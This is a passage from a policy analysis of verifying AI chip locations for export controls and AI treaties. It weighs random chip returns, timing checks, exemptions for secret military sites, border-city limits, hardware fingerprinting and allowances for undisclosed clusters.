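This works well against a company that has shipped most of its servers to China, because few requests would be needed. The number needed depends on the percentage of chips missing from the list the verifier draws from, and hardly at all on the list's length. If the same percentage were missing, 60 requests would do for 4,000 chips or 200,000. But if BIS picks 60 of the 200,000 chips in a country, and 200 of the military's 4,000 are missing, it has only about a 6% chance of picking one of the missing chips. To check the military's cluster properly, it has to send about 60 requests to that cluster.

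That makes returns a greater burden on the owner, relative to ordinary maintenance. Avellar and Grunewald argue that returns would add little to this maintenance. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a country with 200,000 chips would replace about 900 a year, so 60 more removals would be a small addition. But a 4,000-chip cluster would replace only about 18 a year, so 60 requests would more than quadruple the number of chips its staff have to remove.

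False alarms are another problem. Suppose an honest owner misses the deadline for 2% of requests because of holidays, strikes and broken-down trucks. Over 60 requests, the chance of at least one miss is about 70%. If every miss led to an on-site audit, inspectors would soon visit the secret site, which the owner was trying to avoid. The verifier could wait for four misses before sending anyone, which would cut an honest owner's risk of an audit to about 3%. But the chance of auditing an owner with 5% of its chips missing would then be only about 60%.

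### What a military would fear

There is no public record of how a military would respond to random returns, but some objections are easy to predict.

A chip's working memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off. The module around it also has permanent storage for firmware and error records, and a security officer might not accept that this storage contains nothing secret. Someone might also be able to infer from the error records how heavily the owner used the chip. If several chips are soldered to one board, the owner would have to hand over the whole board.

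The chip's return may be the bigger worry, because an intelligence agency could have altered it at the embassy. Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access may also be able to extract a chip's secret key. A cautious military would never put a returned chip back into a classified machine, but it could use the chip in an ordinary office system and install a spare in its place. At an assumed $30,000 each, 60 spares would cost $1.8 million, which most governments that can buy 4,000 chips can afford.

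Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could keep a reserve of chips for owners to use while their own are away. A bank might welcome that, but an intelligence service would be foolish to install a chip supplied by a foreign government in a classified machine.

The verifier would also choose when to make requests. If each server holds eight chips, 60 requests could force the staff to switch off 60 servers, or 480 chips, which is 12% of the cluster. A verifier could do this during a border crisis. A monthly limit on requests would reduce this risk but slow the check.

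Keeping the chip in its owner's sight would ease some of these fears. The military could, for example, bring the requested chip and a test server to a neutral office. The inspector would send a random challenge, the chip would sign it, and the military would take the chip back. The room would need shielding, because a fake chip with a hidden radio could relay the challenge to a real one elsewhere.

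### Would officials accept returned chips as proof?

Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues recommend that BIS initially accept any method that is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They judge that only physical inspections and timing currently meet that standard, so random returns would not yet qualify. Tavenner reports that they found mail-in inspections and the other methods too weak on security.

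Avellar and Grunewald rate random returns as highly effective, though they acknowledge that an owner could put a requested chip's serial number on a different chip or submit a replica. Attestation at the embassy would catch most such tricks, and a hardware fingerprint recorded before export might catch a copied key. Their rating therefore seems reasonable against ordinary smugglers, but a state with a good laboratory would be harder to stop.

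The middle two columns of this table give their ratings. The last column is a judgment about an air-gapped site, except in the bottom row.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access required | What a secret site would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Address, interior and number of chips |
| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, only for setup | Address and interior |
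| Directed video walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive | Address and interior |
| Random returns | High | Relatively invasive | Probably only the country, if the owner delivers the chips |
| Timing check | High | Not invasive | A rough area, if the chips are connected |

The access ratings suit a commercial data center, where the address is public and a visit is a nuisance. But an intelligence service might rather hand over 60 chips than let a check rated "not invasive" narrow down their location, so the ratings are a poor guide for sites like that.

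If BIS followed the CSET recommendation, physical inspections would be the only option for an air-gapped site, and they reveal the most. The CSET team's simulations favored timing over inspections on cost. That is a strong argument for timing at ordinary data centers, but it can't settle the choice for air-gapped chips, because timing requires a network connection. The team sees inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up on suspicions.

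### Exempting secret sites

If the rules exempted military and intelligence sites, the host could avoid all these checks, but nobody outside could tell whether the chips were still there. A corrupt official could sell 1,000 chips from an exempt cluster without the verifier noticing. Smugglers with contacts in a defense ministry would also have good reason to label their orders as military.

If the ministry had to list the exempt serial numbers, the exemption would also reveal to the verifier how many chips the secret clusters had, what type they were and roughly when the ministry bought them. The rules could instead let any 4,000 of a country's 200,000 chips go unchecked, with no list. But the verifier then couldn't tell whether a missing chip was secret, broken or in China, and smugglers could use up the allowance before the ministry did.

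This loss may be tolerable for export controls because it has a limit. Even if all 4,000 chips went to China, they would be less than 1% of the 450,000 that, by one estimate, smugglers took there in 2024 and 2025. But a government would need to keep the exemption small, and many friendly governments might ask for one.

Exemptions are more dangerous in a treaty that limits large training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers exempting data centers with few AI chips, but warns that developers could split one training run across several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips, close to the number used for a typical leading model. The paper therefore concludes that verifiers may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*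 suggests that each country's authorities could require reports of every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or about two servers. Few military clusters would be small enough to avoid this reporting requirement.

### Keeping AI chips away from military bases

Treaty designers could also try to keep AI chips apart from other military secrets. Inspectors could then count the chips without entering a building that holds weapons or a command post.

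A draft treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would go further. Under Article V, countries would gather nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities. According to the commentary, this should be easy to verify for large data centers, since intelligence agencies probably already know where they are. For smaller ones, the treaty's own agency would oversee how each country moved its chips. The commentary on Article VII adds that owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring technology. Until that technology improves, countries would probably have to accept permanent on-site monitoring or switch the chips off.

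Separating the chips from a base would protect the base's other secrets but not the cluster's location. The intelligence service with 10,000 chips has already put them in an unmarked building outside the capital, and it wants to hide where that building is. Some military chips may also have to stay close to the forces that use them, for example on a ship that can't rely on a distant data center. Separation makes more sense for a huge training cluster, because satellites would probably find it wherever the government put it.

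## How much checking power is lost when location is kept coarse?

Proof of which country a chip is in can show an exporter that the chip is not in China, but it can do little else by itself. The verifier would need other evidence to confirm the chip's address, find a hidden cluster or check that a rival is complying with a treaty.

### What each purpose requires

In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for exploring location verification to ensure that chips "are not in countries of concern", as Transformer reported. According to the unsigned proposal built on the IAPS paper, this requires locating chips to within tens to low hundreds of kilometers. Proving which country a chip is in is therefore enough for any chip that can respond, except near some borders. A more precise location wouldn't close the main remaining gap, which is that a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia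 over the internet while the chips stay at the location listed in their paperwork.

Confirming a registered address is harder. Suppose a university in Kuala Lumpur registers 2,000 chips, then sells them to a shell company in Penang, about 300 km away. The chips are still in Malaysia, so all 2,000 pass a country-level check. The sale may be the first step toward smuggling, so the exporter loses an early warning. An ordinary timing check with landmarks in both cities would probably detect the move, but not a sale to a company across town. A verifier needs an inspection or a device in the building to confirm an address, however good its landmarks are.

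CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* recommends that a single organization know each chip's intended location, even after several resales. An organization that records addresses can notice the sale to Penang, but it also holds the list of chip sites that a host state fears. Recording only the country avoids creating that list, but then the organization can't notice the sale.

An undeclared cluster is even harder to find. IAPS judged that coarse checks can't find large clusters, referring to a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required companies to report clusters equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. Proofs that 200,000 chips are in a country don't show whether the chips are in one hall or spread across 50 towns. But finer timing would help only if the hidden chips answered, and an owner who wanted to hide a cluster would disconnect it.

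*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on a search for secret data centers. Coarse location proofs are more useful for tracking than for searching. If a country has bought 200,000 chips and 190,000 respond to location checks, the verifier knows it has to account for the other 10,000.

A treaty that limits computing at declared sites requires the most checking. Baker and colleagues divide the job into checking that a state's declared AI work complies with the rules, that its known data centers aren't doing undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data center or a large scattered collection of chips. If a state moved 20,000 of 100,000 chips from a declared site to a secret one 300 km away in the same country, a check that confirms only the country would still pass all 100,000. Even a perfect location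 for every chip wouldn't show what any of them was computing.

The entries in this table are judgments based on these cases.

| Purpose | Precision needed | Is an in-country proof enough? | Other evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that a chip is outside China | Country, but finer near a border | Yes, if the chip can answer | None |
| Confirm a registered address | Building | No | An inspection or a device on site |
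| Find an undeclared cluster | A few kilometers | No | Sales records, images and intelligence |
| Check a treaty limit at declared sites | Building | No | Monitoring on site and evidence of what the chips do |

### Cities near a border

IAPS warns that cities near borders could be a significant problem, and gives Gdansk, Singapore and Seoul as examples. The table below applies the deadline rule for in-country proofs to landmarks in these cities. The last column shows the area a foreign spy would still have to search if the owner delayed every reply until the deadline and the signal traveled through straight fiber.

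| Landmark | City to rule out | Distance | Deadline | Area left to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 0.67 ms | 14,000 square km |
| Singapore | Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 300 km | 2 ms | 126,000 square km |
| Seoul, South Korea | Qingdao, China | 600 km | 4 ms | 503,000 square km |

The search area grows with the square of the distance, so it is 36 times as large for a cluster checked from Seoul as for one checked from Gdansk. A Polish military cluster would therefore get the least protection in the part of the country closest to Russian forces.

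Moving the landmark away from the border would help. If the verifier put it 100 km beyond Gdansk, 200 km from Kaliningrad, the deadline would double to 1.33 ms and the search area would grow to about 56,000 square km. But a round trip to Gdansk would take at least 1 ms, even through straight fiber. An honest chip there would fail if the cable were more than a third longer than a straight line, or if the chip took more than a third of a millisecond to sign.

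These city-to-city distances also understate the problem. The nearest Chinese coast is only about 380 km from Seoul, which would cut the deadline to about 2.5 ms. Even that deadline is short enough only if the verifier ignores North Korea, which is much closer.

In the Singapore case, a US export check wouldn't normally need to tell Singapore from Malaysia, because neither is under a US arms embargo. But an agreement that required chips to stay in Singapore would have to rule out all of Malaysia, not just Kuala Lumpur. A landmark in central Singapore is only about 20 km from Malaysia, so the deadline for a chip's reply would be 0.13 ms. A chip could easily need longer than that just to sign the reply.

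### Two reasons for a slow reply

Accepting slow replies can protect a military site, but it can also hide a smuggled chip. Suppose a landmark in Gdansk measures how long two chips take to reply, and their owners say both are nearby. One is in a Polish military building 20 km away. It could reply in 0.2 ms, but the army delays the reply to 1.1 ms. The other has been smuggled to Kaliningrad, and its reply takes 1.1 ms because of the distance, so the landmark records the same time for both.

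The verifier can't allow the army's delay without also accepting the smuggled chip. IAPS notes that when a location estimate is poor, it is very difficult to tell whether someone has manipulated the timing or the network is slow. With a firm deadline, the verifier doesn't need to know which it is. If the Polish army kept its delay below the 0.67 ms deadline, its chips would pass and the one in Kaliningrad would not.

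The two kinds of delay conflict only when a site needs more delay than the deadline allows. A cluster in the middle of Australia could delay its reply by many milliseconds and still prove that it wasn't in China. The army site near Gdansk can add less than half a millisecond, and signing the reply may use up all of that.

Relaxing the deadline would weaken the check for everyone. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026) calculate in *5G CATS* that every extra millisecond a verifier tolerates could conceal about 100 km. A 2 ms allowance for military secrecy would therefore allow a chip to be about 200 km farther away. To give the allowance only to military sites, the verifier would have to know which sites were military.

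A late reply can draw attention to a site even without a special rule. In an invented example, a country has 100 sites with AI chips. Six reply late because of bad connections, three because they are military, and one because its chips are really in China. If the verifier investigates all ten late sites, it will catch the smuggler but also send inspectors to the three military sites. Measuring again might clear some of the sites with bad connections, but the military sites would still be late. O'Gara and colleagues list how to reduce false alarms as an open research question.

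The country could avoid singling out its military sites by delaying replies from all 100 sites under the same rule, for example through a national gateway. If all the honest sites could still meet the deadline, only the smuggler would be late, and the inspectors would have no reason to visit the military sites. Around Gdansk, though, the deadline would probably be too short to allow the added delay.

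A determined state may also be able to distort timings or extract a chip's secret key. IAPS expects that imperfect checks would still deter most companies that fear getting caught. The checks would raise costs for a state that doesn't mind getting caught, but they might not stop it.

### Recognizing a chip by its hardware

To reduce the danger of stolen keys, Tee and Happel propose recognizing chips by tiny manufacturing differences. Before a chip is sold, the verifier runs a short program on it with several random numbers, called seeds, and records the results. The program makes different parts of the chip race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies slightly from chip to chip.

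After the sale, the verifier sends one of the recorded seeds, compares the chip's result with the record and measures how long the answer took. Each seed produces a different result, and the verifier uses each seed only once, so an owner can't reuse an old answer.

Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 H200 chips rented from a cloud company. They ran it ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in total. For each chip and seed, they treated eight runs as the record and tried to match the other two to it. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 99.5%. When they used whichever of the two runs matched better, accuracy rose to 100%, with an interval of 98.5% to 100%.

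That is a good result for a first test, but recognizing one of 24 chips is much easier than recognizing one of 200,000. Even if the single-run error rate stayed at 1.2%, each check would misidentify about 120 of the intelligence service's 10,000 chips. Tee and Happel also say that researchers still need to find out whether fingerprints stay the same after a chip has been shipped, restarted or used at a different temperature. Researchers have not ruled out that someone could imitate a chip quickly enough to fool the verifier.

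The program is also slow compared with the signals it would help to time, as each run took about 2.9 seconds. If that varied by only 0.1%, or 2.9 ms, the distance would be uncertain by 290 km, almost as far as from Singapore to Kuala Lumpur. The verifier could time an ordinary signed reply separately, but would then rely on the key again.

Losing anonymity is still the bigger drawback for a secret site. A neutral body could match the fingerprints to the records and give the verifier only a count, but both governments would have to trust it with the full list.

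Protecting the keys better might be safer for the host than fingerprinting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes a sealed enclosure that would make keys harder to extract without ruling out anonymous replies. But nobody has built it yet, while fingerprinting needs only software and a record made before the chips are sold.

### What an exporter needs and what a rival needs

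An exporter can tolerate a lot of uncertainty. Feldgoise told Tavenner that preventing all smuggling would be impossible, and that the broad goal is to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings. CSET expects location checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, despite "significant shortcomings". Avellar and Grunewald also argue that a method can be useful even if some people evade it. If an in-country proof misses a few hundred chips, smugglers gain a little computing power, and officials can still catch the next shipment.

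The exporter also has power over the buyer, because it can refuse the next order if the buyer's answers are unsatisfactory.

Two rivals in a treaty need much stronger evidence from each other than an exporter needs from its buyers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on cheating, and argues that verification and enforcement should make violations many times harder, for example by making a prohibited training run take over 100 times as long. A few thousand missing chips might matter little to an exporter, but they could let a state violate a treaty if it combined them with other hidden chips.

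A false alarm would also be more serious under a treaty between rivals. A Malaysian cloud company that BIS wrongly suspects loses time and perhaps a sale, but if the United States wrongly suspects China of hiding a cluster, one of them might leave the treaty. Rivals would receive information as well as give it, though, so each might accept exposure that a buyer of American chips would resent.

### Could a treaty leave some sites undisclosed?

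A treaty could require states to declare their largest data centers and let them keep a few small clusters secret. Inspectors would monitor the declared sites closely. Location checks on the secret chips would confirm only that they were in the country, and each side would count the other's secret chips. The states would give up little secrecy at the large sites, because satellites can probably find those anyway.

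Whether this is safe depends mostly on how many chips may stay secret. Suppose a prohibited training run would take 100,000 chips three months. An equally efficient secret cluster of 10,000 chips would need two and a half years, and one of 4,000 would need just over six. A cluster of 1,000 would need 25 years, which is 100 times as long as the original run.

The limit would have to cover all of a country's secret chips together, since a developer might be able to link several small sites. It would also have to shrink over time. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that dangerous capabilities may need less computing power in the future, and better algorithms could cut those 25 years to five. States might therefore have to keep renegotiating the allowance, each time asking their militaries to disclose more chips.

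The count is reliable only if the registry is complete. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI hadn't traced about 4.5 million leading AI chips to a particular company, though it had attributed 1.12 million of them to China. Many of the rest probably belong to smaller companies, but even 1% of the 4.5 million would be 45,000 chips.

New chips would be easier to track because very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. If every new chip entered the registry, states would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect that search to be the first part of verification to fail as the clusters that matter get smaller.

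*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines one way to search for hidden chips. It considers groups of 16 to 2,048 chips at sites that use a lot of electricity, excluding declared data centers and cryptocurrency mines. Smaller groups are harder to notice, but a cheater needs more of them, which gives inspectors more chances to find one. If one candidate site in 100 held a group, inspectors would need about 300 random visits for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Most visits would be to ordinary factories and other businesses, so a state that kept its military clusters secret might have to open much of its industry to a rival.

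Avellar and Grunewald note that after the IAEA missed Iraq's secret weapons program, it relied less on checks of declared facilities and began to use a broad range of information about each country. In-country proofs would have the same weakness as those early checks if a treaty relied on them without looking for chips outside the registry.

A treaty could probably work with a small secret allowance if the registry were nearly complete and both sides accepted intrusive searches. An allowance of 1,000 chips might let a military run some AI models in secret. But the intelligence service with 10,000 chips in an unmarked building would have to declare at least 9,000 of them, and could no longer keep all 10,000 there without revealing the building.
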